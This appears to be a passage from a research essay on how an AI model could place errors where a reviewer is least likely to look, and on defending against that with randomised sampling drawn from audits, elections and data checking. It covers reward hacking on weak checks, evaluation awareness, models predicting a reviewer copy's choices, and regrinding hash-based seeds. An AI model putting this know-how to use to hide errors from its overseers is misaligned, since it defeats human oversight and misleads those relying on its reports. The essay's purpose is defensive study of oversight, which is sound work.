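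Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used a stricter standard, counting a program as an exploit only if it contained a known trick, passed a weak check and failed a strict one. After reinforcement learning on the weak check, such programs accounted for most of the gap between weak-check and strict-check scores in all four models the researchers trained. In SpecBench, by contrast, deliberate exploits were rare. However, the researchers had given these four models information about the testing software before training.

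Selecting programs by their visible scores can have a similar effect without changing the model. In an earlier version of the SpecBench study, agents tried to speed up 43 pieces of GPU code. The share of tasks in which the code ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up a realistic workload rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of search to 57.8% after 100. Some of that code may have been sound, because speeding up one small part doesn't always make the whole noticeably faster.

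*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect automatic checks, reports that random errors in the check mostly slow learning down, while errors that a model can learn to trigger cause progress to stall or collapse. A grader who overlooks random segments is therefore less of a problem than one who always overlooks the same ones. The review also reports that nobody has directly measured how often models in training find exploitable errors in the check.

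### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied which segments of a text a reviewer reads and then measured where the model's errors fall. The coding studies come close, but a test is only roughly comparable to a segment. One test can depend on code throughout a program, so a failed test doesn't show where the fault is.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) is probably the most closely related paper. In it, AI agents submit a small set of checkable claims and an auditor verifies some of them. Verifying one claim at random worked about as well as verifying all four, which the paper attributes to deterrence. This is plausible because a one-in-four chance of a check deters a false claim if the penalty for being caught is more than three times what the claim would gain. But the experiment varied only how many claims the auditor checked, and the agents could never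 predict which ones. Zhang and colleagues varied the rule for choosing checks, but they measured what models said about their inputs, not errors in a text.

A direct test could work as follows:

1. Ask a model for a report of 40 segments, each answering a question whose correct answer the experimenter already knows. Shuffle the questions for every report, so that hard ones are equally likely to appear anywhere.
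2. Limit the model's time or number of searches so that it can't research every segment carefully. Otherwise it has little reason to neglect any of them.
3. Tell the model that a reviewer will read the first 8 segments, the last 8, or 8 at random. Tell a fourth group nothing about the review.
4. Score all 40 segments, whatever the reviewer was going to read.
5. Compare the error rate in segments 1 to 8 between reports where the model expected a reviewer to read them and reports where it expected her to read the last 8.

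Lack of skill can't explain a difference in this comparison, because the same model answers the same mix of questions in the same positions. The fourth group would show what kind of change had occurred. If the first 8 segments have fewer errors than usual and segments 9 to 40 have the usual number, the check has improved the part it covers without affecting the rest, as in Zou's pollution data. If segments 9 to 40 have more errors than usual, the model has taken effort away from them.

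A second version would train copies of the model with graders who read only the first 8 segments or only the last 8, without telling the models this. After training, the experimenter would announce a new rule for which segments will be checked. If the errors stayed in place, they would be left over from training. If they moved immediately, that would suggest the model was reasoning about its reviewer.

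The number of reports needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the error rate is 5% in segments the model expects someone to read and 10% in the same positions when it doesn't. About 55 reports in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 5% and 6%, each group needs about 1,000 reports. (Both figures assume that errors in the same report are independent of each other, so a real study would need more.)

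Searching for unexpected patterns takes more data than testing one planned comparison. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a method that screens many possible explanations for where a model's errors concentrate. At their sample sizes, it rarely confirmed a pattern when errors were 5 to 15 percentage points more common in one group than in the other. An experimenter should therefore decide beforehand which segments to compare.

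Even a large experiment of this kind would mainly detect what a model does regularly. A model that placed one serious error in every thousand reports would hardly change the average error rate, and a model that recognized the experiment might not place any errors during it.

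## What a model can infer about its inspectors

A model that can't see which segments will be read can still estimate this from how inspectors usually behave, and even a weak estimate can lower the odds of detection. Inspectors are fairly predictable. Code reviewers pay more attention to the first files than to the last, AI readers often do worst in the middle of a document, and both people and AI models are poor at picking at random. There is much less evidence that models have learned about these habits or use them.

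### Where code reviewers look

Code-review tools such as GitHub list changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) counted the review comments on each file in 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments. The rank correlation was weak (−0.20), but it remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

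Comments are an indirect measure of attention, since a file may get none because nothing is wrong with it. Fregnan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 106 developers reviewed a change of five short files. The developers didn't know that two of the files contained defects. One defect was an unhandled corner case that denied some customers a discount, and the other was a missing "break" that caused overcharging for shipping to the UK. Each developer had one defect in the first file and the other in the last.

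| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the corner case is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but the difference for the missing break could easily be (p = 0.35). On average, the first file was visible on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Nearly three quarters of the developers thought the position of the corner case had no effect on whether they found it, so reviewers can give later files less attention without realising it.

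A model could reduce the chance that a reviewer finds a defect like the corner case from 61% to 36% by putting it in the last file instead of the first. It would need to know only that reviewers start at the top, and nothing about the particular reviewer.

The effect looks smaller in the long-term records of real projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and checked whether each file later needed a bug fix. The share needing a fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth position. This is a crude measure of missed defects, because a later fix may have nothing to do with the change under review, and alphabetical order may put different kinds of file at the top and bottom. Files also received less attention in larger pull requests, with each extra file reducing a given file's odds of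 receiving a comment by about 8.7%.

Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from the alphabetical order of the file list, often starting with the largest changes, the tests or the files mentioned in the description. This makes a file's position a less reliable guide to what reviewers will check, but a model could also learn these other habits.

All of this evidence comes from code. People reading a report may read the summary first and then skip to the conclusion, so the last section may not share the disadvantage of the last file in a list.

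### Where AI readers lose track

An AI reviewer can take in a whole document at once, but models often find facts at the beginning or end of a long input more reliably than facts in the middle. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that large models reading natural text usually do better near the end than at the beginning, though it also reports an exception.

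Recent models still have this weakness. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gave nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, school maths problems surrounded by other material. With the problem in the middle of an input of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), Kimi K2.5 solved only 40% and a Qwen model 4%. Adding a second copy at the end brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end, so the low scores came from the problem's position, not its difficulty. At 64,000 tokens, four models had a measurable drop, and the extra copy eliminated it for only two of them.

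But solving a maths problem and spotting an error are different tasks. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in Chinese financial documents and compared how well nine models detected them at the beginning, middle and end of the documents. Seven models scored highest at the end, and six scored lowest in the middle. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 22.7% at the beginning, 13.1% in the middle and 20.6% at the end.

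If we treat those scores as chances of detection, an error equally likely to fall in any third has an 18.8% chance of being caught. A model that put the error in the middle third would cut that chance by about 30%, to 13.1%. However, most of the models in this comparison were small or old, and not all of them fit the pattern, since GPT-3.5-turbo did best in the middle.

The pattern also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a set of tests on long documents in several languages, accuracy was highest at the edges for tasks involving words and paragraphs. But most models did best in the middle when they had to choose a missing sentence, probably because they relied on superficial cues. A model that applied the usual pattern to an unfamiliar AI reviewer might therefore guess wrong, which can raise its chance of being caught.

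### Choosing at random without dice

A reviewer can avoid these habits by letting a random process choose the segments, since people don't choose evenly when they pick for themselves. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) recounts research by Kubovy and Psotka in which 28.4% of 1,770 people said 7 when asked for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. If a reviewer picked one of ten segments this way, the other nine would have an average chance of about 8% each. A model that avoided only the favourite when placing an error would, on average, lower the chance of that error being checked to about 8%, from 10% under random selection.

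Language models can be much more predictable. Ansari asked models for a random whole number between 1 and N, with N ranging from 5 to 100. Earlier studies repeated such a request many times and counted the answers. Ansari instead calculated each answer's probability from the model's next-token probabilities, which is possible with models whose weights are public.

The calculation covered 15 pairs, each consisting of a model before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In every pair, tuning made the choice of number less uniform. Ansari measured this by the share of the probability that would have to move to make every number equally likely. For Gemma 3 4B, choosing from 1 to 30, that share rose from 13.5% before tuning to 96.6% after. When Ansari supplied the first word of the answer, the tuned model chose 17 with a probability that rounds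 to 100%.

This matters if a report's writer and reviewer are copies of the same model. Given the same request, two copies assign the same probabilities to each answer, so the writer can learn about the reviewer's likely choice from what it would choose itself. If the reviewer is Gemma and picks one of 30 segments in this way, it will almost certainly read segment 17. It would then miss an error in any of the other 29, whereas a reviewer choosing uniformly at random would catch that error one time in 30.

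Ansari didn't test whether one copy could guess another's choice, so this is an inference from the probabilities. In the study, a model's favourite number barely depended on the machine. It was the same on two computers with different hardware and software in 96.2% of 3,715 comparisons. But these were small models that could run on a desktop computer, and each made a single choice rather than picking 8 segments out of 40. Larger models may be better at that.

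A different model would find it harder to guess the favourite. For ranges above 10, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tests on tuned models. The models were more consistent in what they avoided. They almost never chose the first or last number in the range, and they typically chose multiples of 10 at most 12% as often as random choice would. These shared gaps could matter more than the favourites, since they point to segments that nobody will read.

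How predictable a model's random choices are also depends on the exact request. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 chose almost uniformly between −10 and 10 when the request was in English, but its choices were heavily concentrated when the request was in Chinese. Most models also randomized well when they generated four-digit PINs. A copy of the reviewer would therefore need to know roughly what the reviewer had been asked, and some requests would leave the copy little to exploit.

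A model's claim that it chose at random isn't good evidence that it did. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) looked at answers that two models described as random picks between options. Depending on the model and dataset, 65% to 98% of those answers went to a particular target, compared with about 50% for a random choice.

Asking the model for a long random string and using it to make the selection isn't a complete solution either. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 1,000 such strings from each model, and every model used some characters more often than others. It is better to have the model run a random number generator. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) finds that the strongest models can produce reasonably random numbers with tools, or by working through a generator's steps themselves. It also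 warns that the result may be repeatable if another part of the system fixes the generator's starting value.

### Reading a segment without noticing the error

Even when segments are chosen at random, an inspector can read an error without noticing it, and whether she notices it depends largely on the kind of error. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested this with one finished project, a paper with code that analysed earthquake data. He made seven copies, planted a different error in each, and had seven AI models grade every copy three times. The graders received all the project's files as text, so they had access to every error.

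The table gives average marks out of 100 for all seven graders and for two of them separately.

| Planted error | All seven graders | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 92 | 100 |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded data | 14 | 0 | 100 |
| An adjustment for latitude missing from the analysis | 90 | 77 | 100 |
| Wrong main result in the headline | 92 | 87 | 100 |
| Tests that check nothing | 92 | 88 | 100 |
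| Wrong source named for the data | 93 | 90 | 100 |
| A causal claim based on an association | 93 | 86 | 100 |
| A broken reference to a table | 95 | 93 | 100 |

Only the fabricated data changed the average mark much. Six graders gave that copy 0 and Haiku 4.5 gave it 100, for an average of 14. The fall was this large partly because the marking rules required a 0 for any project that used generated data in the main paper.

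A small fall in marks doesn't prove that a grader missed an error, because the marking scheme had 26 items and a grader could notice a wrong headline but deduct only a few points. Alexander reports the marks but not whether the graders' comments identified the errors. GPT-6 Sol's mark fell from 92 to 77 when the adjustment was missing, which suggests that it noticed. Differences of 2 or 3 points are harder to interpret, because in the main experiment a grader's three marks for the same submission differed by almost 4 points on average. Every copy came from a single project, so the 168 gradings can't show how often graders would miss these errors in other projects.

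In a larger test, reported in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 research papers and asked two AI models to review them. A detection counted only if the review identified both the place and the nature of the error. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the claims.

Given only the papers' text and the ordinary request, Pixtral-Large found 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the contradictory numbers, while Qwen2.5-VL found 28% and 1%. Neither model found any case in which a paper reversed the direction of a trend. Both models are older than the best current ones, so a reviewer using a newer model may find more errors overall. The differences between types of error may change less as models improve.

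Other studies have found similar differences. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), AI reviewers caught 40% to 50% of factual errors, depending on the method, but only 9% to 18% of errors that depended on context. He, Gu and colleagues report that two finance students who checked a sample of the financial documents described earlier found 61% of errors that needed only general knowledge and 44% of those that required reasoning.

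Omissions may be even harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times more often than missing ones. It explains that a reviewer can question only items it can name, so it would have to work out what should be there before it could notice a gap.

These differences can matter more than position. An inspector who checks 8 of 40 segments at random and notices 12.1% of the errors in them, the rate in Alharbi's ordinary reviews, has only a 2.4% chance of catching a given error. The earlier figure was 14%, for a reader who notices 70% of errors. A model that learned which errors its inspector overlooks could therefore gain more than one that learned where she looks, much as the Chilean vendors learned to hide or "freeze" their fish.

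A copy of the same model may share those blind spots without either one planning anything. In Alexander's main experiment, 15 of the 21 first projects that Haiku 4.5 wrote received a mark of 0 because they presented generated data as real. Opus 5.5 gave all 21 projects an average of 2 out of 100, while Haiku 4.5 gave them an average of 54. Haiku 4.5 was a lenient grader in general, so it wasn't specifically favouring its own work, but it was a poor check on an error that it often made.

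### What models know about being tested

Researchers have studied a related ability much more closely. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell whether an interaction is a test or real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models using records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions. Each model read a record and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about the record's origin or purpose. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a question that works well for one may work badly for another.

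AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real interaction, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each of the three commercial families, the newest model tested scored highest, so more recent models such as Opus 5.5 may score even higher.

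Part of the score may come from clues unrelated to testing. Li and colleagues found that which model produced a real interaction explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it looked. Interactions involving Claude seemed more like real use, whichever model was judging. A public collection of conversations also differs from the private traffic a developer sees.

These scores measure how well models can identify tests when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would recognise without prompting, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. That argument assumes models answer honestly, which nobody has tested here.

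Another method is to count how often a model mentions being tested while it works. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the published report on the model's testing) describes a rise in such mentions from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. These counts are a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, because it may do so without mentioning it.

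Recognising a test can also affect how a model behaves. Li and colleagues describe several studies in which altering the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested changed how models behaved in safety tests.

A model that recognises a test may still be unable to predict which segments someone will read. Suppose a reviewer draws 20 of 40 segments at random during tests and 4 of 40 in ordinary use. A model that can distinguish the two situations can predict whether a segment has a 50% or a 10% chance of being read, which may affect whether it makes an error at all. This doesn't help it predict where an error would go unread, because every segment is equally likely to be read within each situation.

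Recognising a test could indirectly help a model decide where to put its errors, if the kind of test suggests how it is scored. A model that recognises a maths test, for example, might infer that the scorer checks only the final answer. This is plausible, but the evaluation-awareness results don't establish it, because none of the 20 questions that Li and colleagues drew on is about which part of an output anyone will check.

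There is little direct evidence that models predict which parts of their output will be checked. The nearest recent evidence concerns curiosity about checks in general. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI test seemed driven by wanting to understand how the scorer worked.

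Researchers could measure the ability directly by adapting the same score. They would give a model a finished 40-segment report and a description of its reviewer, ask it to rank the segments by how likely she is to read them, and compare the ranking with the segments she did read. A score well above 0.5 over many reports would show that her choices are predictable. If she picks segments by a secret uniform draw, no model can score above 0.5 on average, so a higher score would suggest that information about the draw is leaking. A high score wouldn't show that the model uses this knowledge when it writes. The experiment proposed in the previous section would test that.

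## Keeping the selection unpredictable in practice

A random draw protects a report only if the reviewer runs it properly. If she draws the segments while the model can still edit the report, or skips a drawn segment because it looks tedious, the 20% chance of catching a placed error can fall to zero. Election officials, accountants, nuclear inspectors and airport police have all faced similar problems. Their rules are a good guide to running a draw, although there is little evidence of how well they have worked.

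### What a draw must satisfy

For a reviewer who reads 8 of 40 segments, the draw has to meet seven conditions:

1. The report is final before she draws. Otherwise the model can find out which segments she will read and move its error to another one.
2. The random numbers come from a source that the model can neither see nor influence. A model that can predict them knows the draw in advance, and one that can influence them can keep trying until the draw misses its error.
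3. Every segment has some chance of selection, including appendices, footnotes and references. An error in a segment she never reads is perfectly safe.
4. The reviewer divides the report into segments herself. If the model does it, it can surround its error with many short, harmless segments or put several errors under one heading.
5. Each report gets its own independent draw. If she reuses an old one, a model that has learned it can avoid the same positions every time.
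6. When the model revises a report after seeing her comments, she draws again from the revised version. Her comments have already shown the model where she looked.
7. She reads the segments she drew. If she replaces difficult segments with easier ones, errors in the difficult ones become harder to catch.

The third condition is only a minimum, since a segment with a 1% chance of selection satisfies it but gets very little protection.

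### Elections: results first, then the dice

In a risk-limiting audit, election officials check a random sample of paper ballots by hand. They keep adding ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot. This limits the chance that a wrong result survives the audit.

Officials first commit to the results and to a list of where the ballots are stored. They then generate a random number, called the seed, in public, typically by rolling dice, and a published program uses the seed to select the ballots. If they rolled the dice first, someone who could still alter the records would know which ones would be checked and could avoid changing them. The published program also helps with the seventh condition, because anyone can run it and notice if officials have replaced a selected ballot.

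A reviewer can do much the same by first saving a copy of the finished report where the model can't change it, and then randomly picking which parts to check.

Calculating the seed from the report itself, for example from its hash (a short code that changes whenever the text does), needs no dice, and anyone can verify the result. But a model that knows the method can calculate the draw before it submits the report. If the draw includes the segment with its error, the model can change a comma and try again. Since 80% of draws miss a single error, it needs 1.25 attempts on average, and only about three even with five errors in different segments. Using the time of submission as the seed has the same weakness if the model decides when to submit.

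The risk limit is a mathematical guarantee that holds if the paper ballots are intact and the draw is fair. It doesn't show that audits deter fraud, which is much harder to demonstrate because an election that nobody tried to rig looks the same with or without an audit.

### Accounts: looking where auditors usually don't

Companies often have the same auditors for years and can learn what those auditors check. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Under its standard *AS 2301*, auditors should include "an element of unpredictability" in the procedures they choose from year to year.

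Two of the standard's examples correspond to the third condition. Auditors can test accounts they would normally skip as too small or low-risk, and they can select individual items below their usual size. If an auditor checks every invoice over $10,000 and none below it, a dishonest employee can submit invoices for $9,900 and be certain that they won't be checked. Checking a few small invoices removes that certainty. The standard also suggests changing the timing of checks, arriving unannounced and varying which locations to visit.

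A separate standard on fraud, the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, gives surprise visits only as examples of what auditors can do. They might count cash without warning or watch a stock count on an unexpected date. The standard also suggests counting stock at all locations on the same day, so that a company can't move goods from a warehouse that has been counted to one that hasn't. Auditors may also keep copies of the count sheets in case someone alters the originals.

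Under the same standard, auditors should look for goods stacked in hollow squares. An auditor who counts the empty space as stock will overstate the inventory, even at the right warehouse.

International Standard on Auditing 240 also requires unpredictability. A revised version applies to audits of periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, according to the *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025) from the IAASB, the board that writes the international standards. National bodies have begun to issue the revised standard, including the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, which published it as *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025).

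The American standards require much less than a random draw. They don't give every item a minimum chance of selection, and they let auditors choose surprise checks by judgment. This is risky because people are poor at choosing randomly. An auditor who adds one surprise warehouse visit a year but always picks a warehouse near the office is still fairly predictable.

There is also little evidence here that the requirement works. The PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* page describes unpredictability as one of two overall responses especially relevant to fraud, but this is a regulator's judgment, and the page gives no figures for how much fraud auditors find through surprise procedures.

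### Nuclear plants: when surprise stops helping

The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement with countries without nuclear weapons lets it make some routine inspections unannounced. How much this helps depends on what the inspected country can see. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, emphasizes that the best strategy depends on what the inspected side learns along the way.

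In a simplified version of his model, a thorough inspection at the end of each year always finds any violation, and the agency can make one additional inspection during the year, which also finds any violation already under way. The country wants its violation to go undetected for as long as possible.

- If the agency announces a mid-year inspection, the country can start on January 1 or just after the inspection. Either way, it goes undetected for six months.
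- If the date is secret and the country must choose its starting date without knowing whether the inspection has happened, the agency can reduce the average to about 4.4 months. It does this by drawing a date at random from the first 63% of the year, with later dates in that range more likely.
- If the date is secret but the country sees the inspection happen, it has two options. It can start on January 1 and go undetected until the inspection, or wait and go undetected from the inspection to the end of the year. The two periods add up to 12 months, so one of them must average at least six.

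In the last case, keeping the date secret doesn't help the agency, because the country can act after it sees the inspection. A reviewer can avoid this problem by waiting for the final version of a report, but a nuclear plant keeps operating after the inspector leaves.

These results are theoretical, so they don't show whether unannounced inspections have deterred any country.

Avenhaus also gives some evidence from practice, using ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In his model, the best probability of checking a passenger is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, and the fines should just cover the cost of the checks. Munich's actual rate of checks roughly matched the recommended rate, but according to a 1997 newspaper report, the fines covered only about half the cost.

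One reason fines fall short, according to Avenhaus, is that people who regularly avoid paying often recognize the inspectors before they can be checked. But fines would also fall short if fewer people were dodging fares than the model predicts, and we can't tell from the income alone which explanation is right. If recognition is the cause, the shortfall shows how a random schedule can fail when people can see the inspectors coming.

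### An airport scheduler that allows exceptions

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR since August 2007. It chooses which inbound roads get checkpoints and when dog patrols visit each of the eight terminals. Tambe and colleagues present such programs as a remedy for the predictable schedules people tend to write.

The police can't always follow the program's choices. For example, they may need a checkpoint on a certain road when the governor is flying, or be unable to put one on another road. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) explains that users can occasionally override the schedule, and that the program alerts them if their changes appear to make it less random.

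A reviewer will also be tempted to make exceptions. Suppose 10 of the 40 segments are dense tables, and whenever she draws a table, she reads an easier segment instead. Her records still show eight readings per report, but the tables have no chance of being read. If she makes this substitution half the time, each table has a 10% chance of being read.

Adding a segment does no harm, because if she reads the summary as well as the eight segments she drew, every other segment still has a 20% chance of being checked.

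The evidence that ARMOR improved security is weak. Gribben (2008) reported that an analysis of a six-month pilot "shows that it works", but that report came from the University of Southern California, whose researchers developed the program. Tambe and colleagues give no outcome data for the airport. They describe a later evaluation of a similar program for the US Coast Guard as the first to provide real-world data. It compared the program's patrol schedules with schedules written by people and included an analysis by a team of mock attackers. An evaluation like this can show that patrols became harder to predict, but not that they prevented an attack, and real attacks are so rare that better evidence may never exist.

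### A way past the k/n limit

Even if the selection is perfectly random, reading 8 of 40 segments can't guarantee more than a 20% chance of catching a single error. The only known way past this limit is to require the work in a form that turns any small flaw into a large one. Data storage is the clearest example.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, consider a client who stores a large file with a company she doesn't trust. The company might delete rarely used data to resell the space, or hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation. The client wants to check that the file is intact without downloading it:

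1. Before uploading the file, she divides it into blocks and uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each one. The company stores the blocks and the tags.
2. Later, she picks some blocks at random and asks the company to prove that it still has them.
3. The company calculates a short proof from those blocks and their tags. It can't produce a valid one if any of the blocks is missing, except by guessing its contents.
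4. She checks the proof with her key, so she doesn't need her own copy of the file.

If the company has corrupted 1% of a 10,000-block file, checking 460 random blocks detects the corruption with more than 99% probability. In the researchers' tests, sampling reduced the time to check a 64-megabyte file from 1.8 seconds to 0.4.

But if only one block is corrupt, the same 460 checks have a 4.6% chance of finding it, which is the k/n limit. Damage that small can still matter, because changing a single bit may make an encrypted file useless.

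Error-correcting codes solve this by adding redundant blocks from which the client can rebuild missing ones. Suppose she doubles the storage by turning a file of 20 blocks into 40, any 20 of which are enough to recover the whole file. The company now has to destroy at least 21 blocks before she loses anything. If it does, checking 8 blocks at random finds at least one missing block with probability 99.9%, whereas the same checks would find a single missing block only 20% of the time. If it destroys 20 or fewer, she might not notice, but she can repair the damage.

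The code works only if the company can't exploit its layout. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) explains that applying one code to an entire large file is too slow, so the client divides the file into groups and encodes each separately. A company that knew which blocks belonged together could destroy 21 from one group, and in a file of a million blocks, 460 random checks would have only about a 1% chance of finding the damage. The client therefore shuffles and encrypts blocks to conceal the groups. She also has to apply the code herself, because the file would be less protected against deliberate damage if the company did it. A reviewer sets the segment boundaries herself for a similar reason.

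Ateniese and colleagues calculate that, with reasonable settings, adding the codes improves the guarantee from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 billion. This protection depends only on the mathematics and on the client keeping her key secret, not on deterring the company.

Any formal mathematical proof can be rewritten as a probabilistically checkable proof, a longer form that a checker can test by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. The checker always accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. Ten independent tests reduce the chance of accepting a false statement to less than 0.1%. The test works because this form spreads the effects of any mistake throughout the proof.

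Ordinary prose doesn't spread mistakes this way, so a wrong figure in segment 30 can leave the other 39 segments unchanged. Applying an error-correcting code to the finished report wouldn't help, because the code only protects the text, including any false claims in it, against later changes. The storage client starts with a correct file, but the reviewer has no correct version of the report to compare with. A checkable proof needs a precise statement and formal rules for proving it, which a claim like "sales fell because of the weather" doesn't have.

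Computer code has a more exact meaning, but one function can still be wrong without affecting the rest of the program. Someone also has to specify what the program should do before anyone can prove that it does. If there is both a specification and a formal proof, a computer can often check the whole proof, so there is no need to sample it.

A reviewer can copy part of the idea by asking for redundancy. Suppose five segments use the same sales figure, and she requires each to calculate it separately from the source data. Software can compare the five results in seconds, so a mistake in only one of them stands out. If the model makes the same mistake in all five, the comparison misses it, but the reviewer has a 69% chance of drawing at least one of those segments. She then has to check its calculation against the source data, since the five results agree. This helps with figures and other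 facts that recur, but it does little for a judgment that appears only once.

### A procedure for the 40-segment report

To estimate the cost, suppose that reading the report in order takes 10 minutes per segment, or 6 hours and 40 minutes in total. A segment drawn at random takes 12 minutes, because the reviewer has to look up definitions from earlier segments. She could then proceed as follows:

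1. Before the model starts, she writes down her rule. She will read 8 segments chosen uniformly at random and, if any of them contains a serious error, the other 32 as well. She can show this rule to the model.
2. When the model submits the report, she saves a copy that it can't access and works only from that copy.
3. She divides the whole text into 40 pieces of similar length, ignoring the model's headings and including any notes, appendices and references.
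4. She removes the jokers and picture cards from a pack of playing cards, which leaves exactly 40, and assigns one card to each segment. She shuffles thoroughly and deals eight. A secure random number generator also works, provided the model has no access to it.
5. She records the draw and checks all eight segments against their sources, reading a little past each boundary. She doesn't replace any of them.
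6. If she sends comments and the model revises the report, she returns to step 2 and shuffles again. She also shuffles again for every new report.

If the preparation takes 10 minutes, the whole check takes 1 hour and 46 minutes, about a quarter of the time for a full reading. Reading the first 8 segments would take 1 hour and 20 minutes, so the random draw takes 26 minutes longer. With the random draw, her chance of reading an error placed by a model that knows her rule rises from zero to 20%.

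The table shows what she would gain by drawing more segments. Every column except the fourth assumes that she notices every error she reads.

| Segments read | Time | One error | One error, if she notices 70% | At least one of five errors in different segments | A contradiction between two segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 h 46 min | 20% | 14% | 69% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 3 h 22 min | 40% | 28% | 94% | 15% |
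| 24 | 4 h 58 min | 60% | 42% | 99% | 35% |
| All 40, in order | 6 h 40 min | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

With these timings, drawing 33 or more segments takes longer than reading the whole report in order. If a single error could do serious harm, a full reading is better, because even with 24 random segments she has a 40% chance of missing it.

The times in the table leave out the extra reading she does when she finds a serious error. If every report contains one such error, she finds it in a fifth of them and then spends another 5 hours and 20 minutes reading the remaining 32 segments of each. This raises her average from 1 hour and 46 minutes to 2 hours and 50 minutes per report.

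She may also want to read segments that the model has flagged as uncertain, or those where an error would do the most harm. She should add these to the eight she drew at random, so that every other segment keeps its 20% chance of being checked. Four extra segments would take another 48 minutes.
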